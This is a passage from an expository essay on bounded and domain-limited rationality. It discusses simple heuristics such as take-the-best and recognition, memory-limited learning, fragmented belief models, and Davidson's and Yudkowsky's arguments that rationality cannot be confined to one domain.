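Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things has more of some quantity. To use it, an agent needs a list of cues, which are yes-or-no facts about the two things. The validity of a cue is the proportion of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it gives an answer at all. The agent then follows three steps:

1. Search: look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
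2. Stop: end the search at the first cue on which the two things differ.
3. Decide: choose the one for which that cue is positive.

If no cue tells them apart, the agent guesses. Suppose someone wants to know which of two cities is larger and has four cues, listed here from most to least valid:

| | Capital | Top football team | University | Trade fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | no | yes | no | no |
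| City B | no | no | yes | yes |

Neither city is a capital, so the agent moves on to football, finds a difference, and picks A without looking at the last two columns. Someone who counted positive cues, a method called tallying, would pick B by two to one.

Take-the-best always agrees with the full weighted sum when each cue weighs more than all the later ones combined, because the later cues then cannot reverse the first difference. Weights of 0.52, 0.27, 0.14 and 0.07 meet this condition, and the sum here favours A by 0.27 to 0.21. With weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, which don't meet it, the sum favours B by 0.35 to 0.25, although take-the-best still chooses A. The condition is similar to separability in a small world, since it stops the omitted variables from changing the choice.

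Gigerenzer and Brighton report a 1999 study in which Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best and tallying with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for estimating weights from data. The study used 20 real data sets, half of them from a regression textbook. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to one half of the data and tested it on the other. Regression fitted the first half best, but on average both simple rules predicted the second half better, and take-the-best did best of all. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, against 7.7 for tallying and regression. Experienced decision theorists asked to predict the outcome had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

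### Why ignoring a variable can improve predictions

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this result by bias and variance. Imagine many agents who each learn from a different sample of the same environment and then predict the same new case. Bias is the distance between their average prediction and the true average. Variance measures how widely their predictions scatter. If we score predictions by the square of the error,

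expected error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the variation that nobody could predict.

For example, a commuter may know that a journey takes 30 minutes on average in dry weather. Rain adds 4 minutes on average, and the day-to day standard deviation is 12 minutes, so the noise is 12² = 144. A commuter who ignores rain predicts 30 minutes on a wet day. This prediction has a bias of 4 minutes and no variance, so its expected squared error is 16 + 144 = 160. A commuter who predicts the average of the wet days so far has no bias but a variance of 144 divided by the number of those days.

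| Wet days so far | Error if the commuter ignores rain | Error if the commuter averages wet days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 180 |
| 9 | 160 | 160 |
| 36 | 160 | 148 |

Rain affects the journey in every row. But after four wet days, the commuter's estimate of its effect is so unreliable that ignoring rain gives better predictions. In early work, tallying similarly did well when the cues predicted the outcome only moderately, when there were ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues overlapped.

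However, a commuter could also trust the estimate only partly. After four wet days, counting just 31 per cent of the estimated delay would give an expected error of about 155, lower than either ignoring rain or trusting the estimate completely. To choose that percentage, the commuter would need a rough idea of how large such delays usually are. Bayesian statisticians supply this kind of knowledge through prior probabilities, and so introduce bias on purpose. Plain regression uses no such knowledge, which makes it a fairly weak benchmark for take-the-best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that standard machine-learning methods did just as well as take-the-best.

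The encyclopedia also points out that the formula above depends on squaring errors. In the tests of take-the-best, answers were scored as right or wrong, and under such scoring bias and variance combine by multiplication instead of addition. The commuter's sum therefore illustrates why take-the-best succeeded but does not fully explain it.

### When recognising fewer things helps

An agent can also gain from not having heard of things. Goldstein and Gigerenzer's *Models of Ecological Rationality* describes a rule that uses this ignorance, called the recognition heuristic. An agent who recognises only one of two objects infers that the recognised one has the higher value.

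The rule works when ignorance is systematic. Few people know how large a university's endowment is, but newspapers mention rich universities more often, so readers are more likely to have heard of them. Recognizing a university's name is therefore evidence that it is rich, though it wouldn't be if newspapers chose which universities to mention at random.

The recognition validity α measures how good a guide recognition is. Take all the pairs in which the agent recognises exactly one object. If the rule gives the right answer in *R* of them and the wrong answer in *W*,

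α = R / (R + W)

The knowledge validity β is the agent's share of correct answers when it recognises both objects and has to rely on what else it knows. When it recognises neither, it guesses and is right half the time.

Now suppose there are *N* objects, of which the agent recognises *n*. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The agent recognises both objects in n(n − 1)/2 of them, exactly one in n(N − n), and neither in (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2. Multiplying each number of pairs by the accuracy the agent has there, and dividing by the total, gives its expected accuracy:

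accuracy = [2n(N − n)α + (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)β] / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose there are 100 cities, with α = 0.8 (the agent's accuracy when it recognises one city in a pair) and β = 0.6 (its accuracy when it recognises both). An agent who recognises 50 cities faces 2,500 pairs with one familiar name, 1,225 with two and 1,225 with none. If it guesses when it recognises neither, it can expect 2,000 + 735 + 612.5 = 3,347.5 correct answers out of 4,950, or 67.6 per cent. An agent who recognises all 100 cities can never use the rule and gets 60 per cent.

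| Cities recognised | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 60.1% |
| 50 | 67.6% |
| 60 | 68.1% |
| 80 | 66.1% |
| 100 | 60.0% |

The formula assumes that both validities stay the same as *n* changes. Recognising every object then gives lower accuracy than recognising all but one if and only if α is higher than β. The last unfamiliar name appears in 2/N of the pairs, and learning it changes the agent's accuracy in those pairs from α to β.

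The assumption matters a great deal. People who learn more city names usually learn something about the cities too. If that raised β to 0.7, an agent who recognised all 100 would get 70 per cent, more than the best figure in the table. If recognition also became a worse guide, with α at about 0.65 instead of 0.8, the agent who recognises 50 would get 60 per cent, the same as the agent who recognises all 100 gets when β is still 0.6.

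The result also depends on the agent forgetting which names are new to it. If someone reads out the 50 unfamiliar names but the agent remembers which 50 it already knew, it can still treat the others as unfamiliar and keep its 67.6 per cent. This fits the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information cannot be expected to harm a single decision maker who has definite probabilities and uses the information properly.

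The recognition heuristic also does not help an agent that is unaware of something. The question names both cities, so a person who has never heard of one can notice that its name is unfamiliar. Nobody mentions damp to the desert tenant, so the tenant cannot use the word's unfamiliarity as a clue.

### Evidence from real choices

Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly said San Diego. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half did not recognise San Antonio. The recognition heuristic, which is to choose the city one recognises, can explain the answers of that half. The other Germans recognised both cities, so they must have chosen correctly on some other basis. With so few people and a single question, the result shows little more than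 that people who know less can sometimes answer more accurately.

Peter Ayton and Dilek Önkal ran a larger test with football in 1997, asking 50 Turkish and 54 British students to predict all 32 matches in the third round of the English FA Cup. The Turkish students knew very little about English football but got 63 per cent right, against 66 per cent for the British. When the Turkish students found one team somewhat familiar and the other completely unfamiliar, they picked the familiar one 627 times out of 662. This is good evidence that people use recognition and that it can replace a lot of knowledge. The British students were still slightly more accurate, so the study doesn't show that people predict better when they know less.

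The reference entry *recognition heuristic* reports a reversal of that kind in the 2002 study. Americans did better on German cities than on American ones, and Germans did better on American cities. Differences in general ability cannot explain this, since each person answered about both countries. But the two sets of cities may not have been equally hard, and the people tested knew different facts about each, whereas the formula describes one agent and one set of objects, with only *n* changing. According to a correction notice for Goldstein and Gigerenzer, the studies in that paper overlap with those in their other publications on the heuristic, so these publications do not count as separate confirmations.

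A person might recognise a city but also know that it has no major football team, which suggests that it is small. In their later review, *The recognition heuristic*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) claim that a substantial proportion of people consistently choose as the heuristic predicts even when one or more such cues contradict it. Their earlier paper cites work by Fritz Strack and Herbert Bless suggesting that people may stop relying on recognition when they distrust their memory, for example after seeing something only briefly.

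### Worlds that are too big for an agent's memory

Bias and variance give an agent a reason to ignore things when data are scarce, and limited memory can give it another even when data are unlimited. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2026) studies an agent that tries to work out which of *N* possible states of the world is the true one. Its memory can be in only *M* conditions. In each period the agent guesses based on its memory's current condition, then receives a signal that may change that condition. Leung calls the world small if *N/M* is small and big otherwise. The same problem can therefore be a small world for an agent with a good memory and a big world for an agent with a poor one. Savage instead defines small worlds by the distinctions they leave out.

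Leung's simplest example of useful ignorance has three equally likely states and three memory conditions. Each of three signals supports a different state and is *I* times as likely in that state as in either of the others. An agent that considers all three states can use one memory condition for each and guess whichever state the latest signal supported. In the long run, it guesses correctly a fraction *I*/(*I* + 2) of the time.

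Another agent never guesses the third state. It uses the spare memory condition as a halfway point between the other two and is slow to leave a settled opinion, so one misleading signal rarely changes its guess. As it becomes slower to change, its accuracy approaches (2/3) × I²/(1 + I²). It is always wrong when the third state is true, but it is the more accurate of the two agents overall if *I* is between 1 and 3.

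| Strength of signals (*I*) | Considers all three states | Ignores one state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 64.1% |

Leung proves that for any problem, an agent with enough memory does best to ignore nothing, and that its accuracy is then close to an ideal Bayesian's. In a big world, where the problem is large relative to the agent's memory, the agent can do better by ignoring states that are unlikely, unimportant to guess correctly, or hard to tell apart from others. For instance, someone confident of their own ability might do best never to consider that they are why their team keeps losing. To an observer, this would look like ordinary overconfidence. Two agents with the same initial beliefs, aims and evidence can disagree forever because one has more memory than the other.

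These results come from comparing ways of using memory while knowing all the states and the probability of every signal. An agent with three memory conditions could hardly make that comparison itself. The model shows that ignoring a state can be the best policy for a limited agent, but not how such an agent would come to adopt it.

### How an agent finds the right rule

The main difficulty for the ecological view is that an agent with a collection of rules must work out which environment it is in and which rule suits that environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no simple rule of the kind it surveys, such as tallying, predicts well across all the common test data sets, although for almost every data set some simple rule does. An agent that can choose the right rule across many environments seems to have the general rationality that the view was meant to replace. Even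 to use take-the-best, an agent must know and rank the validities of its cues before it can look up the first one.

An agent can follow a rule that suits its environment without having chosen the rule itself. Norway rats prefer food they have smelled on another rat's breath, which usually protects them from poison, and Goldstein and Gigerenzer suggest that this preference is genetically coded. If so, natural selection would have matched the rule to the environment. The rats' lack of judgement also has a drawback, since in an experiment by Bennett Galef and colleagues they followed the rule even when the neighbour whose breath they had smelled was ill.

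Agents can also learn which rule to use by trying several, keeping a score for each, and gradually favouring the one that has done best. They don't need a theory of why it works. This kind of learning is simple, but it can be slow. If one rule is right 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, then after ten independent trials of each, the better rule has the higher score only about six times in ten. After a hundred trials of each, it has the higher score about nine times in ten.

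Keeping score also requires the agent to sort its problems. Suppose comparing flats on rent and commute leads to a good choice 90 per cent of the time in the desert town and 40 per cent in the port, while asking a local for advice works 70 per cent of the time in both. A tenant who spends half their time in each place and keeps one score per rule will find that comparing works 65 per cent of the time, and so will ask for advice everywhere. A tenant who keeps separate scores for the two places will compare in the town, ask in the port, and choose well 80 per cent of the time. This tenant only needs to notice which place they are in, and can do without a concept of damp, because the damp they cannot perceive varies with the place.

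This weakens the objection considerably, since keeping score is a much more modest ability than reasoning well about everything. The objection remains, though, because the learner needs feedback, fairly stable conditions, and some visible sign of which environment it is in. It also needs the same standard in every environment, namely that a rule with more successes is better than one with fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Gigerenzer's school remains committed to general standards such as consistency, because an agent cannot rank cues by validity unless the ranking is consistent.

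Gorazda (2021), in *Can we remain rational in the large world?*, objects that ecological rationality predicts behaviour only weakly and stops being a useful guide to decisions. He thinks that outside small worlds the only reasonable method is repeated trial and error, which may eventually turn a large world into a small one. His objection seems too harsh for agents who get regular feedback, because they can use their past scores to decide what to do next. It applies better to a tenant who has just arrived in the port, has no scores from anywhere like it, and has to sign a lease by the end of the week.

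## The view that beliefs need to agree only within a fragment

People may divide their beliefs into fragments, much as a tenant can keep one set of scores for the desert town and another for the port and choose well in both places. Those who require only local coherence hold that beliefs must be consistent within each fragment, but that beliefs in different fragments may contradict each other without making the agent irrational.

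### Lewis's map of Princeton

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard example in 1982, drawing on his own beliefs. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true, although any two of them could. Once he noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

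In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how a man with these beliefs might behave. If a passer-by on Nassau Street asks the man which way is north, he points across the street. If a passenger on the train asks, he points along the track. Each answer fits a different, internally consistent map of the town. On one map the street and the railway both run east–west, and on the other they both run north–south. They are parallel on both maps, so his belief that they are parallel guides him everywhere.

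Egan objects to crediting Lewis with a single, inconsistent set of beliefs because this would not explain what Lewis does. It is hard to say how anyone would walk to the station while relying on all three beliefs at once, but Lewis gets around Princeton without difficulty by relying on one consistent map at a time.

### Why a finite agent cannot check everything

Cherniak's example of 140 beliefs showed that no finite agent could find every conflict of this kind with a truth table, because each extra independent proposition doubles the number of rows. Faster methods exist for many sets of beliefs, but computer scientists know of none that is fast in every case.

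Dividing the beliefs into groups makes the task manageable. An agent that sorts 140 propositions into 14 groups of ten and checks each group separately needs only 14 × 2¹⁰ = 14,336 rows. But it will miss any contradiction that arises only between groups. Lewis's three beliefs would pass the check if one of them were in a different group from the other two.

In 1981 Cherniak proposed a weaker standard, which he called minimal rationality. An agent must make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that would help it reach its goals, and it must sometimes remove inconsistencies from its beliefs. If it never did either, we would have no grounds for saying that it had beliefs. He later added an argument about memory that Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, find convincing. Creatures like us have to find relevant memories quickly, so we need a short-term store small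 enough to search fast, even though the search will leave out most of what we know.

### What information is available for which purpose

Minimal rationality does not specify which inferences an agent must make. Elga and Rayo try to be more precise, and find that relaxing the usual rules of probability is harder than it looks. Suppose we require only that an agent never be more confident of a claim than of anything that obviously follows from it. If *B* obviously follows from *A*, and *C* from *B*, then

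P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(C)

so the agent must be at least as confident of *C* as of *A*. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps like these. An agent that respected every step would therefore have to be certain of every theorem that followed from axioms it was certain of, however long the proof.

Elga and Rayo avoid this by giving an agent several sets of probabilities, each tied to a type of situation. They call this list an access table. In their example, someone is trying to complete a six-letter word ending in "mt". She knows the word "dreamt", can spell it and uses it in essays, but it does not come to mind. If a friend asked whether "dreamt" was an English word ending in "mt", she would say yes at once.

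Suppose a correct entry earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 5, and a blank scores nothing. With some invented probabilities, her access table might look like this:

| Situation | Probability that "dreamt" is right | Expected points for writing it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend suggests "dreamt" | 0.99 | 9.85 | write it |
| The word has not come to mind | 0.02 | −4.70 | leave a blank |

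Under Elga and Rayo's rule, an agent should maximise expected utility using the probabilities for its current situation. The solver does this both times. A single probability could not explain both choices, because she would write the word in both situations if it were above 1/3 and in neither if it were below. Someone who had never learned the word would have a low probability in both rows.

The model also requires some logical competence. In each situation, the agent's probabilities must fit together for the sentences it is attending to. Elga and Rayo give the example of Watson, who can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence amounts to the claim that it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both. If Watson glances at it and gives it a 10 per cent chance, the bet seems worth £10 and he should take it. If he works through the sentence piece by piece,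 each piece he attends to gives him another logical fact to use, until he sees that the sentence cannot be true and keeps his £5.

Elga and Rayo treat stopping to think as one of Watson's options, with its own expected utility. This raises the same difficulty Savage had in accounting for the effort of thinking, since deciding whether to think also takes thought. They accept that at some point an agent must simply act.

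Even local coherence can be too demanding. A card player thinking about aces and hearts may know that the chance of drawing an ace is 4/52, a heart 13/52, and the ace of hearts 1/52. The model requires the player to give "an ace or a heart" a probability of 16/52 immediately, although most people would forgive someone who needed a moment to work it out. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this and describe their version as simplified.

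Bjerring and Tang (2023) raise a more general objection in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. In the standard models, if a single fragment contains all the premises and inference rules needed for a proof, the agent already knows the conclusion, however long the proof is. They argue that this also causes trouble for Elga and Rayo's theory. Fragments seem to explain well why people fail to connect beliefs they acquired separately, but they explain less well why a student with all the axioms and rules in view can still fail to see a theorem.

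### Beliefs as answers to questions

Egan uses fragments mainly to explain how people can fail to use what they know, rather than to deal with long proofs. He describes someone whose television goes dark in a power cut and who then goes upstairs to check email on a computer that uses the same supply. When the computer fails to start, he slaps his forehead, because he already knew that it needed electricity. He had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, like the tenant who understood damp but left it out of the comparison.

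The philosopher Seth Yalcin suggested in 2018 that an agent's beliefs are more like an atlas, with different pages for different questions, than a single map. In his model, a question divides the possibilities according to its possible answers, and an agent holds a belief relative to a question. Egan's example of Lucille shows why the question matters. She says she doesn't know when asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says yes, of course. The same fact settles both questions, but the first divides the possibilities by every name the child might have had, while the second divides them only by whether the name was Gretl.

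Yalcin's idea suits an agent that is rational in a limited domain, since a domain is a set of questions. Unlike Lucille, the tenant from the desert has no beliefs about damp and cannot yet ask about it, so a hint would help Lucille but not the tenant.

Two fragments can also guide a person at the same time. In a case that Egan adapts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. To describe him, we have to say which activity each fragment guides as well as when it is active.

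Egan doubts that it is always more rational to have unified beliefs. If the evidence shows that a flat is damp, a tenant who believes in every setting that it is dry responds to the evidence worse than one who believes in some settings that it is damp and has no opinion in others. Separate fragments can also prevent the spread of beliefs from an unreliable source. A driver in Baltimore doesn't need to think about the streets of New Brunswick. It would be a serious problem if only the New Brunswick map came to mind in Baltimore, though Egan leaves open whether that would be a failure of rationality.

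### Evidence about how people store beliefs

Elga and Rayo use fragments to describe an agent's choices and take no position on how its mind stores information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the stronger claim that people really do keep beliefs in separate stores. They compare this with the idea of a single web, in which any change to one belief leads to adjustments in all the others. The two accounts make opposite predictions:

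- Corrections: in a single web, accepting a correction removes the old belief. With separate stores, a person can keep both.
- Settings: in a single web, an irrelevant change of surroundings should not affect what someone recalls. With separate stores, it often should.
- Stubborn beliefs: in a single web, people should be most reluctant to revise logic and arithmetic, because so much else would have to change. With separate stores, the most stubborn beliefs are those with the most copies, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum think are flattering beliefs about oneself.

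They cite a 1994 experiment in which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people 13 messages about a warehouse fire. According to one message, cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in the room where the fire started. In one version of the study, the next message withdrew this, and over 90 per cent of the people in that version later remembered the correction. But about 90 per cent of those who saw a correction still mentioned the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire, for example by blaming burning paint for the toxic fumes. This fits separate storage, but the correction also removed the only explanation people had been given, so they may have kept using it because they had no other.

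Research on conditioning shows a clearer effect of setting. A dog that learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings can unlearn this in another room, but it will salivate at the bell again when it returns to the first. Similar recoveries have occurred after as many as 160 unlearning trials. This is good evidence that the setting controls which lesson is active, but weaker evidence of contradictory beliefs, because a dog can consistently believe that the bell means food in one room and not in the other.

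In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked the same questions again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. This would not happen if the second guess were the first with random error added. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the delay gives people access to a different fragment. But the same result could occur if people drew a few facts at random from one large store each time.

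Bendaña and Mandelbaum also propose tentative rules for how fragments work. A new place opens a new fragment, and a reminder of the place reactivates it. If two fragments that contradict each other become active together, they merge, and the weaker belief is deleted or set aside. This would explain how Lewis corrected his map. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suspect that the truth lies between the two accounts, and do not claim to have shown that the single-web account is false.

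### Whether the agent is at fault

Even if people store beliefs separately, we can still ask whether Lewis was at fault before he noticed the conflict. In *Encapsulated Failures*, Jenkin (2025) describes two answers for cases where the structure of the mind stops a belief from responding to a reason the agent has. Lenience is the view that the belief is not required to respond, while austerity is the view that it is required to respond just as much as any other belief.

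Lenience is appealing because people do not choose how their minds are divided, and it seems unfair to demand what they cannot do. The argument for austerity is that the structure of an agent's mind is part of the agent, unlike a threat or another outside force. Jenkin attributes an austere view to Cristina Borgoni, and notes that Donald Davidson similarly required coherence across the whole mind. The dispute concerns only reasons the agent already has, which for Jenkin include any it can use in some part of its thinking. It therefore does not apply to the tenant who has never heard of damp.

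Jenkin rejects Lenience because Lewis's beliefs seem clearly irrational, and their inconsistency is only part of the problem. Suppose Lewis had changed them on a whim and happened to settle on northeast–southwest. His beliefs would then be consistent and true, but he would still have ignored his memories of walks and landmarks.

Jenkin also finds Austerity too harsh. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who understands refraction, and the fleeting belief that it is bent hardly seems irrational. Nor does Austerity distinguish between two employees who both get excellent reviews, one who believes she is doing well but feels anxious and inadequate, and another who feels confident but believes he will be fired at any moment. Jenkin thinks his belief is more irrational than her anxiety.

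Her own view, Architectural Sensitivity, keeps the requirement to respond to reasons everywhere but makes failures less irrational the more closed off the relevant part of the mind is. She applies it to emotions as well as beliefs:

| Case | How closed off | How irrational |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's directions | weakly, since attending to both beliefs removes the barrier | highly |
| The anxious employee | moderately, since feelings can change with time and therapy | moderately |
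| An experienced chess player who knows the rule for castling but fails to see that the move is available | moderately, since practice can train perception | moderately |
| The stick in water | strongly | very weakly |

Jenkin argues that this view fits our judgements about such cases better than its rivals do, though she accepts that those judgements could be mistaken. Her verdict on Lewis seems too severe if he had no reason to look for a conflict. Attending to both beliefs would have removed the barrier, but an ordinary walk along Nassau Street would not prompt him to think about the railway. He would be more clearly at fault if he had been planning a route between the street and the railway. This difference can be captured in Elga and Rayo's model, in which looking for a conflict is an option with benefits and drawbacks.

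### Anna's preface

In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) uses fragments to remove an apparent conflict between rationality and consistency. Anna has written a history book and has good evidence for every claim in it. She knows she makes mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one claim is false. Each of her beliefs seems rational, but they cannot all be true.

Lai argues there is no conflict, whether or not Anna's beliefs form a single system. If they do not, the demand for consistency does not apply to her, because it assumes a single system. If they do form one, she has constant access to all her beliefs and her reasons for them, like an author who can keep a two-sentence book in mind. Lai thinks she would then have no good reason to believe what she wrote in the preface.

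Both halves of the argument have problems. If the demand for consistency doesn't apply to Anna, that may mean she is not irrational, but her beliefs still cannot all be true. And even with a perfect memory, she would have imperfect evidence. Suppose the book contains 300 independent claims and her evidence makes each of them 99 per cent likely. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she should expect at least one mistake.

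Lai considers the related reply that Anna might have missed evidence against one of her claims, and answers that such doubts would lead to scepticism. If remote possibilities counted, nobody could rationally believe that the furniture was still in a room they had just left. But Anna can be 99 per cent confident of each claim and still expect a mistake somewhere among 300. Her case is therefore a difficulty for anyone who requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent, even if only within a single fragment.

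### Whether fragments can explain away anything

If we can add a fragment whenever someone contradicts themselves, we can make any behaviour look coherent. Egan regards this as an urgent problem for the view, and its defenders have proposed different ways to limit this freedom. Elga and Rayo require the situations in an access table to be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description of what the agent does. Bendaña and Mandelbaum require fragments to match how the mind stores information, so experiments on memory can provide evidence against a proposed fragment.

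Lewis's case passes the first of these tests. Two fragments, one for the street and one for the train, would account for any number of his answers and predict the next one. Suppose instead that he stood at the same spot on Nassau Street, was asked twenty times which way was north, and pointed in a different direction each time, with no pattern. We could attribute twenty fragments to him, but they wouldn't help us predict where he would point next, and it would be simpler to say that he was guessing.

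These limits prevent empty explanations, but they do not show whether the agent is rational. A landlord may remember that his flat is damp whenever he claims on his insurance, and sincerely forget it whenever he shows the flat to a tenant. Two fragments describe him well and predict what he will say next. By Jenkin's standard he is still highly irrational, because a simple question about damp would remind him.

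## The view that rationality confined to one domain is not rationality

On the fourth position, an agent is rational in every domain or in none. A rational agent need not know everything, but it must apply its standards, such as consistency and respect for evidence, in every domain. The landlord who forgets about the damp whenever he shows his flat is therefore not rational during viewings or at other times, even though he reasons well enough in each setting.

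Two surgeons might both know nothing about bonds. One says so and asks an adviser. The other is sure that bonds issued in spring do best, has no evidence for this, and says that evidence is for medicine. The first is ignorant, while the second refuses to apply a standard outside surgery that she relies on within it. The arguments for this view count mainly against the second surgeon. One is about what it takes to have beliefs at all, another is about what it takes to understand a rule, and a third is about what an agent can lose by having inconsistent beliefs.

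### Why one belief needs many others

Davidson (2004) argues in *Problems of Rationality* that nobody can have a single belief on its own. We could not credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting if they had no true beliefs about water, cold or solidity. Kirk Ludwig gives the example, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, of believing that there is a gun in a desk drawer. Someone who believes this must also believe that guns fire bullets, that desks are solid, that drawers open, and a great deal more.

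Beliefs also have links to action. A person who thinks it is about to rain and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. If a man never did anything of the kind, we would have little reason to say that his belief was about rain. Davidson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief has its content partly because of its links to other beliefs, to desires, and to the things in the world that cause it.
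2. Many of these links are rational ones. Some beliefs are evidence for others, and a belief together with a desire can give a reason to act.
3. If an agent's attitudes lacked most of these links, nothing would make them beliefs about one thing rather than another.
4. An agent that has beliefs at all is therefore largely rational.

The same requirement appears when we try to understand a stranger's language. Suppose a man says something that might mean the price of plutonium is rising. What his words mean depends on what he believes, but much of our evidence for his beliefs comes from his words. Davidson compares this to having more unknowns than equations. We have to start by assuming that the man is mostly consistent and mostly right about ordinary things, and then revise that assumption where it fails. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

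Davidson concludes that the basic standards of rationality are not optional. He imagines a tenant choosing among three houses that rent for $1,000, $800 and $600 a month. The tenant prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because each step adds little to the rent, but prefers the small house to the large one because that difference is big. When told that this cycle violates decision theory, the tenant replies that those are Davidson's standards, not the tenant's. Davidson thinks he should never have asked the tenant to accept the theory, because anyone with preferences already follows its principles most of the time, so someone who breaks them goes against their own standards.

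This seems right for simple logic but less convincing for decision theory as a whole, since we can understand the tenant despite the cycle. Davidson himself says that there is no definite list of basic principles, and that nobody can settle in advance which departures from them we could still understand.

Psychologists have objected that people often reason badly even about simple matters. In one experiment that Ludwig describes, people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to turn over as few cards as possible to check that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. The right answer is E and 4, but many choose E and 5. Ludwig replies that we can identify this as a mistake only because we already assume that the people understand the instructions, want to follow them, and know what vowels are. He borrows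 a comparison from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who points out that most of us can see well even if we fall short of some superhuman standard of eyesight.

### What Davidson's divided mind allows

A largely rational person can still be irrational in some respects. For Davidson, the clear cases of irrationality are when an agent departs from its own standards. A man who believes that his lottery ticket will win is irrational if he also believes that he holds one ticket among millions and that the draw is fair, but not if he has inside information.

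Ignorance alone does not meet this test. Davidson remarks that it is sensible to try to square the circle if you don't know it is impossible. One of his own mistakes is harder to classify. He once walked into his neighbour's house in Princeton, which was a mirror image of his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought her very kind, and when he saw unfamiliar furniture, he supposed his wife had been rearranging the room. He never considered that he was in the wrong house, so he did not reject that explanation against the evidence. But he usually held that he ought to look for another explanation when his own became far-fetched, and this time he did not.

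Davidson explains more serious failures by dividing the mind. In his example, a man moves a fallen branch from a park path into a hedge. On the tram home he realises that it may stick out and hurt someone. He judges that, everything considered, going back is not worth the trouble, but he gets off the tram and goes back. His wish to move the branch is one of the reasons he considers, and the others outweigh it. The same wish then leads him to ignore his principle of doing what he judges best, though the wish is not a reason against that principle.

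One person's thought often causes another person's thought without being a reason for it. For example, someone who wants a neighbour to visit may plant a beautiful flower, and the neighbour comes to see it without knowing of the wish. Davidson suggests that parts of a single mind can affect each other in the same way. Each part is more consistent than the whole, and the boundary between them lies where reasons stop having their proper effect. An agent can therefore believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not bald, so long as he never puts the two beliefs together. Davidson thinks nobody can knowingly believe the contradiction that he is both.

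This is close to the fragments that Egan uses to describe Lewis's mistake about Princeton, but Davidson still counts the agent as irrational. His essay *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, which sets out the theory, admits a tension between dividing a mind and interpreting it charitably. *Davidson on rationality and irrationality* (1999) goes further and argues that the divided mind is inconsistent with his holism, the view that attitudes have content only as parts of a large network.

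The objection would succeed if the parts shared nothing. But Davidson describes them as overlapping territories, and Lewis's two maps share a great deal, including what a street is and what north means. A few local conflicts seem compatible with holism if both parts share most of the network.

Holism therefore rules out an agent that is rational only about surgery, because a surgeon's beliefs about an operation depend on beliefs about bodies, knives, time and other people. Holism still allows a surgeon who reasons well about most of life and badly about bonds. Davidson's argument supports the claim that any agent with beliefs is largely rational, which is weaker than the claim that it must be rational in every domain.

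### The scientist outside the laboratory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning, addresses single domains more directly. In *Outside the Laboratory* (2007), he considers the proverb that scientists are no wiser than anyone else once they leave work. He thinks it is exaggerated but true enough to be alarming. He compares such scientists to an apprentice shepherd who can count sheep passing through a gate but stares blankly when asked to count apples. We would suspect that the apprentice did not understand counting.

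His main example is a scientist who designs careful experiments at work but believes in a spirit world at home. Asked why, the scientist admits to having no evidence and says that observation cannot settle religious questions. Yudkowsky concludes that this person "literally doesn't know why you have to look at things". The argument has four premises:

1. To find out about something, an agent has to interact with it, so that what the agent believes comes to depend on how the thing is. Nobody can draw an accurate map of a city with their eyes closed at home.
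2. This holds for every subject, because the laws of probability are the same everywhere.
3. Someone who understood why experiments work would see that the reason applies to every subject.
4. The scientist does not apply it to spirits.

The scientist has therefore learned experiments as a ritual, much as the shepherd learned to count sheep because he got no dinner if the total was wrong. Yudkowsky adds that he would then wonder whether to trust the scientist even at work, especially on questions that strong evidence has not yet settled.

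The scientist might say that she needed no experiment because the spirits spoke to her directly. Yudkowsky answers that hearing a voice is itself an observation, and she has to ask how likely it would be if there were no spirits. Suppose she had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that spirits exist, and that she is twice as likely to hear an inner voice if they do than if they don't. Hearing the voice then raises the odds from 1:999 to 2:999, a probability of about 0.2 per cent.

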